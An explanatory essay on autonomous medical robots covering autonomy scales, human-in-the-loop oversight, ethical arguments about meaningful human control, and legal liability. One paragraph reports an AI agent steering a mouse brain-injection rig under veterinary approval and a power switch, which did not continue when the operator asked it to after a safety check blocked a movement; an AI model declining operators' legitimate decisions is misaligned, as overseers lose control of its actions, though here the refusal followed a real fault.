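# Human control, fallback layers and explanations as safeguards for autonomous medical robots

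## Medical robots that act on their own, and how far they do

A medical robot is a computer-controlled machine that moves surgical instruments, a needle, a radiation source or an artificial limb as part of a patient's care. Surgical robots are the best-known kind. Most of them make no decisions, and their instruments copy the movements a surgeon makes with the controls at a console. A smaller group of medical robots carries out part of a treatment from a plan, without a person guiding the tool by hand. In laboratories, researchers have built robots that view the tissue, work out the next step and take it.

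Engineers, ethicists and lawyers have proposed three safeguards for medical robots that act on their own: a human who approves, watches and can stop the robot; fallback layers for when the robot or the human fails; and explanations that let surgeons, patients and investigators understand what the robot did. What each safeguard must achieve depends on which decisions the robot has taken over, and public accounts of medical robots often misstate which decisions those are.

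### Copying the surgeon's hands, or carrying out a plan

Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system set the pattern for the ordinary surgical robot in 2000. The instruments on the patient's side exactly replicate the surgeon's movements at the controls, and the machine makes no decisions. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues call this arrangement transparent teleoperation in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, and they consider it the key feature that won such robots regulatory approval. It has also allowed the manufacturer to argue that the surgeon is wholly responsible unless the equipment breaks down.

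A robot that acts on its own has to sense its surroundings (with a camera, ultrasound or some other instrument), turn what it senses into a plan, and move. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine follows a set course with small corrections, so its behaviour is predictable, but it fails if conditions change too much. An autonomous machine copes with a large change by making a new plan. The distinction matters for safety because people can take their time checking a fixed plan beforehand, but have very little time to check one made during an operation.

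### Grading autonomy

In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed the six-level scale that later reviews build on. They modelled it on the levels for self-driving cars. At Level 2, the operator no longer controls the robot continuously, but starts a task, takes their hands off the controls and steps in when necessary, which Yang and colleagues call discrete control. At Level 3, the robot also proposes how to do the task. They compared a Level 4 robot to a trainee surgeon operating under a senior colleague's supervision, and described Level 5 as science fiction.

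In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this scale to robots on the American market. Their version starts at Level 1, so teleoperated robots count as Level 1. They screened 37,981 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older models that had gained new functions.

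| Level | Name | What the robot does, and what the human keeps | Robots in Lee and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the user's commands | (level not used) |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or supports a movement; the human keeps continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Performs a specific task that a human starts and monitors | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Generates a strategy; the human selects or approves it | 3 |
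| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | 0 |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation with no human | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles for transplant. All three had clinical test data, compared with only 13 of the 42 robots at Level 1.

That count ends in December 2023 and is now out of date. In August 2026 the FDA authorised Aletta, a robot that draws blood without a person guiding the needle. Operating theatres have changed less. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that in September 2026 Intuitive announced European clearance for force feedback on its da Vinci 5. Force feedback gives the surgeon a better sense of the tissue, but the surgeon still makes every decision.

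The grades are less objective than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues put robotic bone milling at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0*, a review of the computerised operating theatre, puts it at Level 4. Graders can disagree because a single number has to cover both deciding and acting. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that an international technical report on medical electrical equipment avoids this problem by treating four functions separately: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In bone milling, software generates a plan, the surgeon selects it, the machine executes it and the surgeon monitors. A grader who looks mainly at execution will therefore give a higher number than one who looks at selection. Knowing who or what performs each function is more useful for designing a safeguard than knowing the overall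 level. The level also does not measure danger, since, as Lee and colleagues caution, risk depends on the procedure.

### One stitch, with the human in, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes what the human has to do. Suppose a robot is about to place one stitch in the cut edge of a bowel.

With the human *in the loop*, the camera measures the edge, and the software marks on a screen where the needle will enter and leave. The needle does not move until the surgeon accepts the marks. Engineers call this an approval gate, meaning a point the robot cannot pass without a human's acceptance.

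With the human *on the loop*, the same software picks the same two points and the needle moves at once. The surgeon watches and has a control that stops the needle.

The human is *out of the loop* when the robot moves the needle and nobody is watching, or when nobody could intervene before the needle has gone through the tissue. A surgeon who stands beside the robot but has no time to react is out of the loop in practice.

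The cases differ in what happens if the surgeon does nothing. With the surgeon in the loop, the robot does not place the stitch, whereas with the surgeon on the loop, it does, even if the needle is in the wrong place.

Real systems mix in-the-loop and on-the-loop control. In Yang and colleagues' example of Level 2, the surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon monitors and intervenes as needed. The surgeon is in the loop when choosing the suture's path and on the loop while the robot makes each stitch. This mixture is usually called supervised autonomy, in which the robot plans and carries out a task while a human watches, approves steps and can stop it.

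### Robots that already carry out a plan on patients

Bone was an early target for surgical robots, and it suits them because it keeps its shape. TSolution One, made by Think Surgical, prepares bone for hip and knee replacements. Planning software fits the procedure to the patient's anatomy. The surgeon validates the plan and registers the anatomy by matching the plan to the actual bone. The robot then mills the cavity for the implant while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. According to Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, the robot performed its first total knee replacement in Busan, South Korea, in August 2012, and its main limitation is that it cannot tell one type of tissue from another and simply makes the planned cuts. Keeping the cutter out of muscle and ligament therefore depends on a good plan, accurate registration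 and an attentive surgeon.

Radiosurgery destroys tissue with focused radiation. Clinicians set the target and dose in advance, then supervise without steering while a robotic platform such as CyberKnife, which the FDA approved in 2001, delivers the radiation. Laser eye surgery, as *Surgery 4.0* describes it, follows the same pattern. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence under real-time supervision.

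The AquaBeam system, from Procept BioRobotics, treats an enlarged prostate with a jet of water. An ultrasound probe in the rectum and a camera in the urethra provide the images for a treatment map, which defines what the jet will remove. *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* (Navaratnam, Abdul-Muhsin and Humphreys, 2018) describes how a robotic arm then delivers high-pressure saline while moving lengthwise and rotating. Lee and colleagues grade the system at Level 2.

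Lee and colleagues describe the safeguard that Level 2 and Level 3 robots share, in which the surgeon reviews and decides what the robot may execute before it acts. After that, safety depends on supervision. In their summary table, they state that the surgeon watches TSolution One's cutter, but not which control stops it or how quickly, and they do not mention stopping the waterjet at all. These details matter because supervision is only as effective as the supervisor's means of interrupting the robot.

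The blood-drawing robot, Aletta, is better documented on this point. FDA (2026) describes the sequence. A phlebotomist (a person trained to draw blood) starts the session, and the machine guides the patient to position the arm. The patient or the supervisor presses a button. Aletta then scans with near-infrared light and Doppler ultrasound, finds a vein and distinguishes it from the arteries. It applies the tourniquet, prepares the skin, inserts the needle, changes the collection tubes, disposes of the needle and puts on a bandage. The supervisor confirms that the tubes fill in the right order and checks afterwards that they are full enough.

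The machine can stop in several ways, most of which need no human. If the scan shows no suitable vein, the machine doesn't attempt a draw. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw ends. Other sensors can pause the procedure and alert the supervisor, who may be overseeing up to three machines at once.

The FDA's account describes no step in which a human approves the vein. Aletta picks its target on the patient's body during the procedure and proceeds. In that respect it is more autonomous than a bone mill that removes far more tissue. The phlebotomist is on the loop, and can give each machine only a third of their attention when all three are running. Regulators could accept this partly because little can go wrong with a blood draw.

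The clinical results are good, but the success rate leaves out every patient whom the machine declined. The manufacturer, Vitestro (2026), reports that in a trial with 1,633 patients in Dutch outpatient departments, the first needle succeeded in 94.5 per cent of cases in which the machine had identified a suitable vein. Adverse events, all mild, occurred at a rate of 0.6 per cent. The FDA rates the device as comparable to or better than trained phlebotomists under the same condition. A cautious machine should decline a doubtful vein, but these results don't show how well it would perform on all patients. Vohnoutka (2026), in *FDA Clears First Robot That Draws Blood On Its Own*, notes that US patients may see the device in Europe before it arrives in American laboratories.

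### Soft tissue: phantoms, dead organs and live animals

The waterjet and the eye laser both remove soft tissue, but neither has to grip it, pull it aside, cut around a vessel or sew it. Those tasks make up most of the work in most operations. They are hard to automate because soft tissue changes shape as soon as an instrument touches it, so a scan from the day before soon stops matching what is under the camera. Attanasio and colleagues therefore list planning for soft tissue as an open problem, but regard the removal of prostate tissue in benign enlargement as commercially solved.

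Researchers test such robots in three settings. A *phantom*, or artificial organ, lets a team repeat a task under identical conditions and measure, for instance, how even the stitches are, but it has no blood supply and little of the variety of real anatomy. *Ex vivo* tests use real tissue outside the body, often from pigs. This tissue has a realistic texture and varies between specimens, but it doesn't bleed or move with breathing. *In vivo* tests take place in a living animal or patient, where tissue moves with each breath, blood from a torn vessel can block the camera's view, and a mistake can cause harm. Success in one setting is weak evidence of success in the next. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues warned in 2024 that encouraging results on advanced suturing came from phantoms and ex vivo tissue, and that performance might be much worse in more realistic conditions.

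By 2026 the record of autonomous surgery had grown only slightly. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), an overview led by surgeons and engineers at King's College London, has two entries under autonomous surgery: joining bowel in pig models and removing the gallbladder on ex vivo pig organs. The bowel work included an operation on a living pig in 2022, according to HuffPost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο*.

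The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced in August 2025 that its robot had retracted tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal, all autonomously. The robot worked from the endoscope's images alone. Large pre-trained vision models identified what was in view and estimated its depth. A control program chose the movements, and the robot corrected its course using the live images. The team had trained the program by trial and error in a simulator called SurRoL, then used it on the real robot without further training.

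Earlier methods tended to fail on living tissue under changing light, so this is a real step, but a limited one. The three tasks assist with surgery but do not make up a whole operation, and the university's announcement gives neither the number of animals nor a success rate. CUHK describes the robot as a "third hand" that takes over routine work while surgeons concentrate on harder decisions.

None of these accounts describes a robot that dissected or sewed a patient's soft tissue according to its own plan. In September 2026, Nordqvist wrote that the most advanced demonstration was still on experimental tissue and that surgeons controlled operations in hospitals.

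NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* describes an experiment on a mouse in which a company connected an AI agent, a language model that can operate equipment, to a motorised injection rig. The agent chose one of 19 gene therapies for epilepsy, calculated where in the brain to inject it and steered the needle. A human surgeon opened the skull. A veterinarian approved every irreversible step and held a switch that could cut power to the motors. At one point a calibration fault produced a target of 34 mm on an axis with a range of 30 mm. A safety check blocked the movement, and the agent did not continue when the operator asked it to. The article relies on a post by the company's chief executive, and nobody yet knows whether the treatment reduces seizures. The design is still instructive because the agent chose the treatment while humans could withhold approval or cut the power.

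### The humanoids of July 2026

Some headlines in the summer of 2026 suggested that robots could already perform surgery on their own. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) reported on gallbladder removals at the University of California San Diego, but its subheading states that skilled human surgeons were controlling the robots remotely. New Atlas correctly called the robots teleoperated in its title, *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery*, but the article then said that two humanoids finished one of the operations "solo".

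Centrum.cz's *Humanoidní robot poprvé odstranil žlučník živému praseti* describes operations on live pigs in which a surgeon controlled a commercial humanoid robot, about 1.5 metres tall, from a few metres away. He sat at a console with stereoscopic glasses, and the robot reproduced each movement of his hands with a delay of 156 milliseconds. Active work at the console took 56 minutes in the first operation and 32 in the second. During the second, there was a minor bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, and the team controlled both. The robots also needed recalibration partway through.

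The experiment tested whether a light, fairly cheap, general-purpose robot could hold standard instruments in an ordinary operating room. Such a robot might one day help hospitals that cannot house a da Vinci. The robot made no decisions, so it belongs at Level 0 on the scale of Yang and colleagues, below the machine that draws blood.

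## The ethical case for keeping a human in charge, and the case against

When a surgical robot chooses some of its own movements, people disagree about whether a surgeon must stay in charge. Supporters argue that somebody must answer for harm, that a robot needs a person to control it, and that some choices during an operation depend on what the patient wants. Critics reply that a surgeon may make a good robot's work worse, that requiring a surgeon keeps robots from people who have no access to one, and that the surgeon may be there mainly to take the blame.

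### Who answers for harm

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the argument about responsibility its best-known form. He begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual lists what a machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and takes responsibility for them. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer. Machines that learn upset this arrangement:

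1. People can fairly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
3. Some of the harm such a machine does will therefore have nobody who can fairly answer for it.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He added that only something that can appropriately be punished can be responsible, and that punishing a machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

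The argument for keeping a surgeon in charge needs two more premises. The first is that somebody must always answer for harm to a patient, and the second is that a surgeon who approves the robot's plan and can stop it has enough control to be that person. Matthias himself saw a problem with using a human checker. He gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the program.

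The premise about learning fits today's surgical robots only loosely. A bone mill follows a plan that the surgeon has validated, and the CUHK robot finished its training in a simulator before it touched an animal. A manufacturer can test a program that no longer changes and describe what it does. This restores only some of the control that Matthias thought lost, because engineers cannot read what a neural network has learned. As Matthias points out, they can only give it test cases and watch the output, and a patient's anatomy may resemble none of the test cases.

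O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues (2019), in *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, doubt that the gap exists. They argue that a robot learns within the aims and limits its designers set, so even its failures are of a foreseeable kind. For example, designers could have anticipated that a care robot might give a hundred times the right dose. If a robot is so unpredictable that it injures people, they consider it defective, and the courts can penalise whoever is behind it. They also cite AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Some of its moves astonished experts, but anyone could predict that it would play to win. This comparison only partly supports their argument, because a particular cut can injure a patient, and a surgeon who knows the robot's general aim still can't predict where it will make that cut.

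Their division of responsibility into three parts is more useful. *Accountability*, as they define it, is a system's capacity to explain its actions. A device like an aircraft's flight recorder can support it by logging the inputs, internal state and outputs of the robot's software. *Liability* is the duty to compensate the patient, and it falls on the manufacturer, the operator or whoever maintains the robot, depending on what went wrong. *Culpability* concerns punishment. It requires a person who intended the harm or did not take care to avoid it, so a robot can never be culpable.

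When responsibility is split up this way, much of it does not require a surgeon beside the robot. A recorder can log the robot's actions with nobody in the room, although O'Sullivan and colleagues concede that a complete log of a very complex system may still not explain what the system did. An insured manufacturer or hospital can pay compensation. Culpability is harder to assign, but even a surgeon in the loop is culpable only if they did something wrong. Some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a vehicle on Mars, controlled remotely with a 20-minute signal delay, that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss, as it does with other accidents through taxes and insurance.

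So anyone who wants to keep the surgeon in charge has to argue that patients are owed a person who was in control at the time, not merely a person or company that pays afterwards. That argument depends on what counts as being in control.

### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and diplomats wanted humans to stay in control of lethal force but had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person in the loop may only press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when those actions respond to reasons, even if everything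 they do has a prior cause.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

On this account, people lack this kind of control, even when they have signed a form, if they cannot respond properly under the circumstances or are not in a position to understand what the system can actually do.

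To see how the conditions work, suppose a robot is freeing a piece of bowel that contains a tumour, and its path runs close to a ureter, one of the two tubes that carry urine from the kidneys to the bladder. The software has marked a zone around the ureter that the blade may not enter. The surgeon has accepted the plan and is watching.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the team's reasons, which for this cut are to remove the whole tumour and to leave the ureter intact. The most important fact is the ureter's current position, because it shifts when an instrument pulls on the tissue around it. If the forbidden zone stays where the scan put it, the robot is not tracking that fact and may cut the ureter while following all its instructions. The robot does better if the zone moves with the ureter. If the tumour has grown onto the ureter, however, the team's two reasons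 conflict. A robot programmed to clear all the tumour would cut the ureter, while one programmed to respect the zone would leave cancer behind. Either robot could still satisfy the tracking condition by stopping and letting the surgeon choose, since the surgeon is part of the system that has to respond to reasons.

If the blade nicks the ureter, the injury can be traced to the surgeon as one of its causes, because she accepted the plan. But if the manufacturer never told her that the camera cannot pick out a ureter under fat, she could not have understood what she was approving. The injury must then be traced instead to the engineers who knew of the weakness, or to the managers who bought the robot without arranging proper training. If it cannot be traced to anyone who understood the robot well enough, the robot was not under meaningful human control, even though a surgeon stood next to it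 throughout.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven believe that a highly autonomous system can still be under human control. Their tracing condition requires only one suitable human somewhere in the chain of design and use, and that human could be an engineer. Their conditions therefore don't settle how closely a surgeon has to supervise.

Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, take up that question. They reason that robots have no moral duties, so the duty to prevent harm falls on people according to their skills and roles. What it demands of the surgeon changes with the robot's autonomy level:

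- At Level 0, the design itself keeps her in control.
- At Level 1, the robot may resist her hand, for instance at the edge of a forbidden zone. She must be able to override it, and must have enough time and information to judge when to do so. If the robot has learned to draw the zone itself, she has to check it more often than if she had drawn it.
- At Level 2, she has to keep watching and be ready to step in promptly.
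- At Level 3, she has to understand why the robot proposes its strategy, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time.

How much supervision a robot needs depends on the tissue it works on as well as its level of autonomy. Ficuciello and colleagues compare ROBODOC, which mills the thigh bone for a hip implant, with STAR, an experimental robot that has stitched bowel in an anaesthetised pig. Both are at Level 2, but soft tissue moves, so STAR's supervisor has to look more often and judge whether the robot's adjustments to that movement are sensible.

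The ureter lies in soft tissue, and in the invented case the software drew the forbidden zone. On this view, the surgeon should check the zone each time an instrument pulls on the tissue, not just when she accepts the plan. Ficuciello and colleagues give no number of checks or seconds for any level, so a hospital would still have to test how much supervision is enough.

### Choices that depend on the patient

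According to the argument from judgement, when an operation departs from the plan, surgeons may stop, change the aim or accept a new risk, and the right choice can depend on what the patient wants. If a tumour has grown onto the ureter, one patient would accept damage to a kidney for the best chance of getting rid of the cancer, and another would not. The camera image is the same for both patients, so it can't be used to tell which choice is right. The decision therefore belongs to someone who has talked to the patient and has the patient's trust.

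Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, defend keeping a surgeon in the loop with a fictional case. A robot called Jasmine completes a planned operation but misses a treatable cancer right next to the target while no surgeon is in the loop. Six months later the patient returns with a much larger tumour. The case is weak support, because a surgeon might have missed the tumour too. They also discuss a stronger variant, in which the robot recognises the cancer and could cut it out, alert the surgeon or ignore it. Better vision would not help the robot choose among these, since the patient agreed to a different operation. Jones and Bramstedt want developers to give the robot a way to report that it is unsure.

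Patients may also care about who or what operates on them. In *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, Chappell and Teven (2023) consider a hypothetical patient with severe swelling after breast cancer treatment. Her surgeon recommends a robot that would perform parts of the operation automatically. They argue that even if such robots had better results, a patient who understood this and still refused should get the usual operation, from another surgeon if necessary. They also expect human supervision to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, partly because an algorithm may be less reliable than a person when a patient's vital signs suddenly change.

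A critic could answer that surgeons can ask patients about their values before the operation. A patient could say what to do if the tumour involves the ureter, and the team could program the answer into the robot. That would work only for complications that somebody has thought of, and a surgeon's judgement matters most when a complication is unforeseen.

However, the argument is narrower than its supporters sometimes imply. Few patients have views about the spacing of stitches, but their values matter when deciding whether to continue, what to remove and which risks to take. The argument therefore supports requiring human approval at those points, but it doesn't show that a surgeon has to watch every movement in between.

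Little evidence exists about what the people involved want. İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, interviewed ten specialists, including gynaecologists, nurses and engineers, about a miniature robot that would remove polyps from the womb or block the fallopian tubes. Members of every professional group raised the need for a doctor's oversight. One gynaecologist thought it could be hard to determine who was responsible for a complication, and a nurse thought patients might not trust a fully autonomous machine with such an intimate procedure.

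These findings are weak evidence. The robot was a concept with no prototype, and the interviews lasted about 20 minutes on average. The researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews, and reconstructed the quotations from those notes. They recruited participants through their own professional networks. Their abstract lists two anaesthesiologists, but the table of participants lists none and has an extra nurse and an extra engineer instead. The professions given for some quotations also don't match the table.

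A bigger problem is that, before the interviews, the researchers told participants that a doctor would supervise the robot, approve every irreversible step and be able to stop it at any time. People who then said that a doctor should stay in control were endorsing the design they had just heard described. İnam and colleagues also interviewed no patients, so the study's findings on patients' trust are professionals' guesses.

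### When a supervisor makes a good robot worse

If a robot performs a task better than a surgeon does, a surgeon who overrides it will sometimes replace a good action with a bad one. Whether supervision still pays depends on how often each of them goes wrong. Let *e* be the share of the robot's steps that would cause harm, and *c* the share of those that the supervisor stops in time. Let *f* be the share of good steps that the supervisor wrongly interrupts, and *h* the chance that a wrong interruption causes harm. If all the harms are equally serious, supervision makes the patient safer only when

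*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h*

Suppose, as an invented example, that a supervisor stops half of a robot's harmful steps and wrongly interrupts 2 per cent of its good ones, and that one in ten wrong interruptions causes harm. If the robot errs in 1 per cent of 10,000 steps, the supervisor prevents 50 harms and causes about 20. If it errs in only 0.1 per cent, the supervisor prevents 5 and still causes about 20. A surgeon whose supervision reduces harm with one robot could therefore increase it with a more accurate robot, even if the surgeon's skill stays the same.

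Real rates would shift as the robot improved. A surgeon who came to trust the robot would probably interrupt less often, but might also catch fewer errors. The harm from a wrong interruption also varies. Pausing a bone mill may only cause a delay, but pausing halfway through sealing a bleeding vessel could be dangerous.

Supervised robots have already outperformed surgeons in some comparisons. Ficuciello and colleagues describe a study of 78 hip replacements, all planned with ROBODOC's software, in which either a surgeon prepared the bone by hand or the robot milled it. No thigh bone fractured during surgery in the robot group, and the implants fitted better on X-ray. In pigs, STAR joined bowel better than expert surgeons did on several measures. But ROBODOC works under a surgeon's supervision, and STAR lets the surgeon adjust its position. Both comparisons were between a supervised robot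 and a surgeon working by hand or at a console, so they don't show whether either robot would do better unsupervised.

The critics have a stronger case in emergencies. Ficuciello and colleagues, who otherwise defend human control, suggest that a robot might one day treat severe bleeding from an aneurysm (a bulge in a weakened artery) before a surgeon could review a plan. They propose a new grade between Levels 3 and 4, restricted unconditional autonomy, for robots that may choose and carry out one limited task without approval. They knew of no robot with this autonomy. A defender of human control can accept the proposal if a surgeon decides beforehand when the robot may act without approval and understands what it will do. The rescue could then be traced back to the surgeon even though she took no part in it while it happened.

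To make their case generally, the critics would need trials that compare the same robot with and without a supervisor who can intervene, and that count the harm done when the supervisor wrongly interrupts the robot. Defenders would need to show that surgeons notice a robot's errors in time to stop them.

### Patients who have no surgeon

*Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery* (Seifi, Sahrai and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world will need 160 million additional operations by 2030. If every robot must have a qualified surgeon in charge, robots can do little for places without one. Matthias's point about the absent pathologist applies here too. For some patients, the alternative to an unsupervised robot is no operation, so a robot somewhat worse than a good surgeon might still save lives.

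Ficuciello and colleagues find a milder form of the problem in microsurgery, the repair of tiny vessels and nerves under magnification. Few surgeons can do it, and automation could help less expert surgeons offer it. But if only a highly experienced microsurgeon can tell when the robot is going wrong, less expert surgeons cannot properly supervise it. The benefit then depends on whether people can learn to supervise an operation they could not perform themselves. Ficuciello and colleagues do not answer that question.

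The usual reply is that autonomous robots may be too expensive. Ficuciello and colleagues warn that fully autonomous surgical robots might cost so much that only wealthy patients, or people in extreme settings such as space, would ever use them. *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics*, the outline for a debate at the Hamlyn Symposium, suggests that freely available AI models could make the software cheap, but notes that the robots, data collection, cybersecurity and specialist staff would still be expensive. A hospital without a surgeon may well also lack an anaesthetist and intensive care, which a robot that only operates would not provide.

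One phlebotomist can already oversee three Aletta machines, and a surgeon could supervise a robot from another city. But the connection may fail during remote surgery, so O'Sullivan and colleagues consider letting the robot continue by itself if that happens. A robot supervised remotely would therefore still need some autonomy.

The access argument would be strong if its supporters could show that unsupervised robots give patients better results than the care they would otherwise get, at a price their hospitals can afford. Opponents would need to show that remote or shared supervision could reach the same patients. They also worry that rich patients would get a robot and a surgeon while poor patients got only the robot, and good results alone would not settle that concern about fairness.

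### Someone to take the blame

One uncomfortable objection is that the human in the loop may have no real work to do. O'Sullivan and colleagues ask why, if AI can take control, anyone needs a human in the loop "other than to provide responsibility". Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers. Critics of clinical AI similarly call clinicians *liability sinks*, because legal liability for a faulty system tends to fall on the doctor who used it.

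On Matthias's account, a person is responsible because they had control. O'Sullivan and colleagues get this order wrong when they suggest that the need for someone responsible may be reason enough to keep the human in the control loop. A hospital that posts a surgeon beside a robot she cannot realistically stop gains someone to blame but does not make the patient safer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible without the right kind of control may be unfair and difficult for courts to enforce.

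Jones and Bramstedt leave ultimate accountability with the surgeon, but they also insist that she keep full power to intervene. Holding her accountable is fair only if she has that power in practice, and a stop button alone doesn't guarantee it. She also needs to see the problem, understand it and have time to act.

Ficuciello and colleagues offer the best protection against scapegoating, which is to spell out the surgeon's supervisory duties in advance. She might then be to blame for an injury if she neglected those duties and more careful supervision might have prevented it. If she did what they required, the inquiry should turn to other people. In the ureter case, a surgeon would have a good defence if she checked the forbidden zone after every pull on the tissue and nobody had told her about the camera's weakness.

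To show that surgeons serve as crumple zones, critics would need cases in which surgeons were blamed for harm they could not have prevented. Defenders would need to show that supervising surgeons have enough information, time and authority to change the outcome. A recorder that logged what the surgeon's screen showed and how long she had to react would give both sides better evidence than people's memories of the operation.

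## What the law asks of the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer

Suppose a robot is removing a gallbladder under a surgeon's supervision. It has to clip and cut the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the common bile duct, the tube that carries bile from the liver to the bowel. The software marks a duct on the screen, the surgeon accepts the plan, and the robot cuts the common bile duct instead of the cystic duct. The patient needs a second operation to restore bile drainage from his liver, and he wants compensation.

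The accident could have happened because the software marked the wrong duct and the surgeon accepted the mistake, or because the plan was right but the tissue shifted and the robot cut in the wrong place before she could stop it. Either way, the patient can sue the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer, but he has to prove different things against each. Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, still describes liability for the failure of an autonomous surgical system as unresolved, so the likely answers come from general rules and cases about simpler robots.

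### The surgeon's negligence

To win a negligence suit in the United States, a patient has to prove that the surgeon owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon, and harmed him as a result. A surgeon owes that duty to any patient she treats, and a severed bile duct is plainly harm. The parties will dispute the standard of care and causation, and the patient will nearly always need another surgeon to testify on both. The injury alone is weak evidence of negligence, because a careful surgeon can also damage a bile duct.

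If the software marked the wrong duct, the patient's expert can point to the critical view of safety, which surgeons learn to obtain before cutting anything. They clear away fat and scar tissue until they can see only two structures entering the gallbladder, the cystic duct and its artery. A surgeon who accepted the software's plan without this view could hardly defend herself by pointing to the mark on the screen. *In the Hands of a Robot* (Pai, Jeyaraman and colleagues, 2023) reports that courts have mostly treated robots as tools that assist surgeons, and have expected surgeons to check what a robot proposes.

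The claim is harder to prove if the plan was right but the robot did not follow it, because the patient has to show that a competent surgeon would have seen the error and stopped the robot in time. If nobody could have reacted that fast, the surgeon's failure to press the stop control did not cause the injury. The patient might still argue that the surgeon should never have used this robot on a badly inflamed gallbladder, where the ducts are difficult to tell apart.

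The European Union has no single law of medical negligence, so the rules vary by country. Most countries require proof of fault, harm and causation, much as American law does, but some make it easier for the patient to prove a case. Under the German Civil Code, a court presumes an error when the injury came from a risk that the people treating the patient could fully control, such as faulty equipment. It is debatable whether a hospital can "fully control" the output of a neural network. Sweden, Denmark and Finland compensate many avoidable injuries through patient insurance, without requiring the patient to prove fault.

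The patient may also claim he never properly agreed to the robot's use. Pai and colleagues advise surgeons to explain which steps the robot will assist with, the small risk of a malfunction and the alternatives. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* reports that participants wanted to know whether the surgeon or the robot would perform each step. All of them expected the surgeon to be physically present throughout, so a surgeon who planned to supervise from another room would be wise to tell the patient beforehand.

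In 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a consent case about a patient who had suffered nerve damage after surgery with the bone-milling robot ROBODOC. The court held that doctors may use a new method but must warn patients that it may carry unknown risks. The patient still lost, because the doctors had disclosed the risk of nerve damage, the risk that materialised. By the same reasoning, a patient whose surgeon had warned of bile duct injury might lose a consent claim over that injury even if the surgeon had said too little about the robot's novelty. The patient could still sue the surgeon for negligence.

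### The hospital's own fault, and its staff's

In the United States, a hospital can be liable for its own negligence and for that of its employees, such as a nurse who sets up the robot wrongly. Many surgeons are not hospital employees, so the patient may have to show that the hospital itself was at fault, for example by letting an untrained surgeon supervise the robot, failing to maintain the machine or ignoring earlier warnings about it.

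The facts of *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, decided by the Washington Supreme Court in 2017, illustrate such a claim. In September 2008 Fred Taylor had his prostate removed at Harrison Medical Center with a teleoperated da Vinci robot. His surgeon had performed between 80 and 100 open prostate removals but only two with the robot, both supervised by an experienced colleague. Taylor's was his first unsupervised robotic operation. The hospital credentialed surgeons, meaning it authorised them to use the robot, after only two supervised operations. Other hospitals in the state required three or four, and experts testified that surgeons did not become confident with the robot until they had done 150 to 250.

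Intuitive, the manufacturer, had advised surgeons to start with simple cases and not to operate on patients who had a body mass index of 30 or more, or earlier surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor's index was 39, and he had undergone three such operations. Intuitive also instructed surgeons to tilt patients steeply head-down, but the surgeon did not do so because of Taylor's weight. The surgeon found a tear in the rectal wall and converted to open surgery. Taylor survived with kidney and breathing failure, incontinence, and nerve and muscle damage, and died about four years later. His surgeon and the hospital settled before trial.

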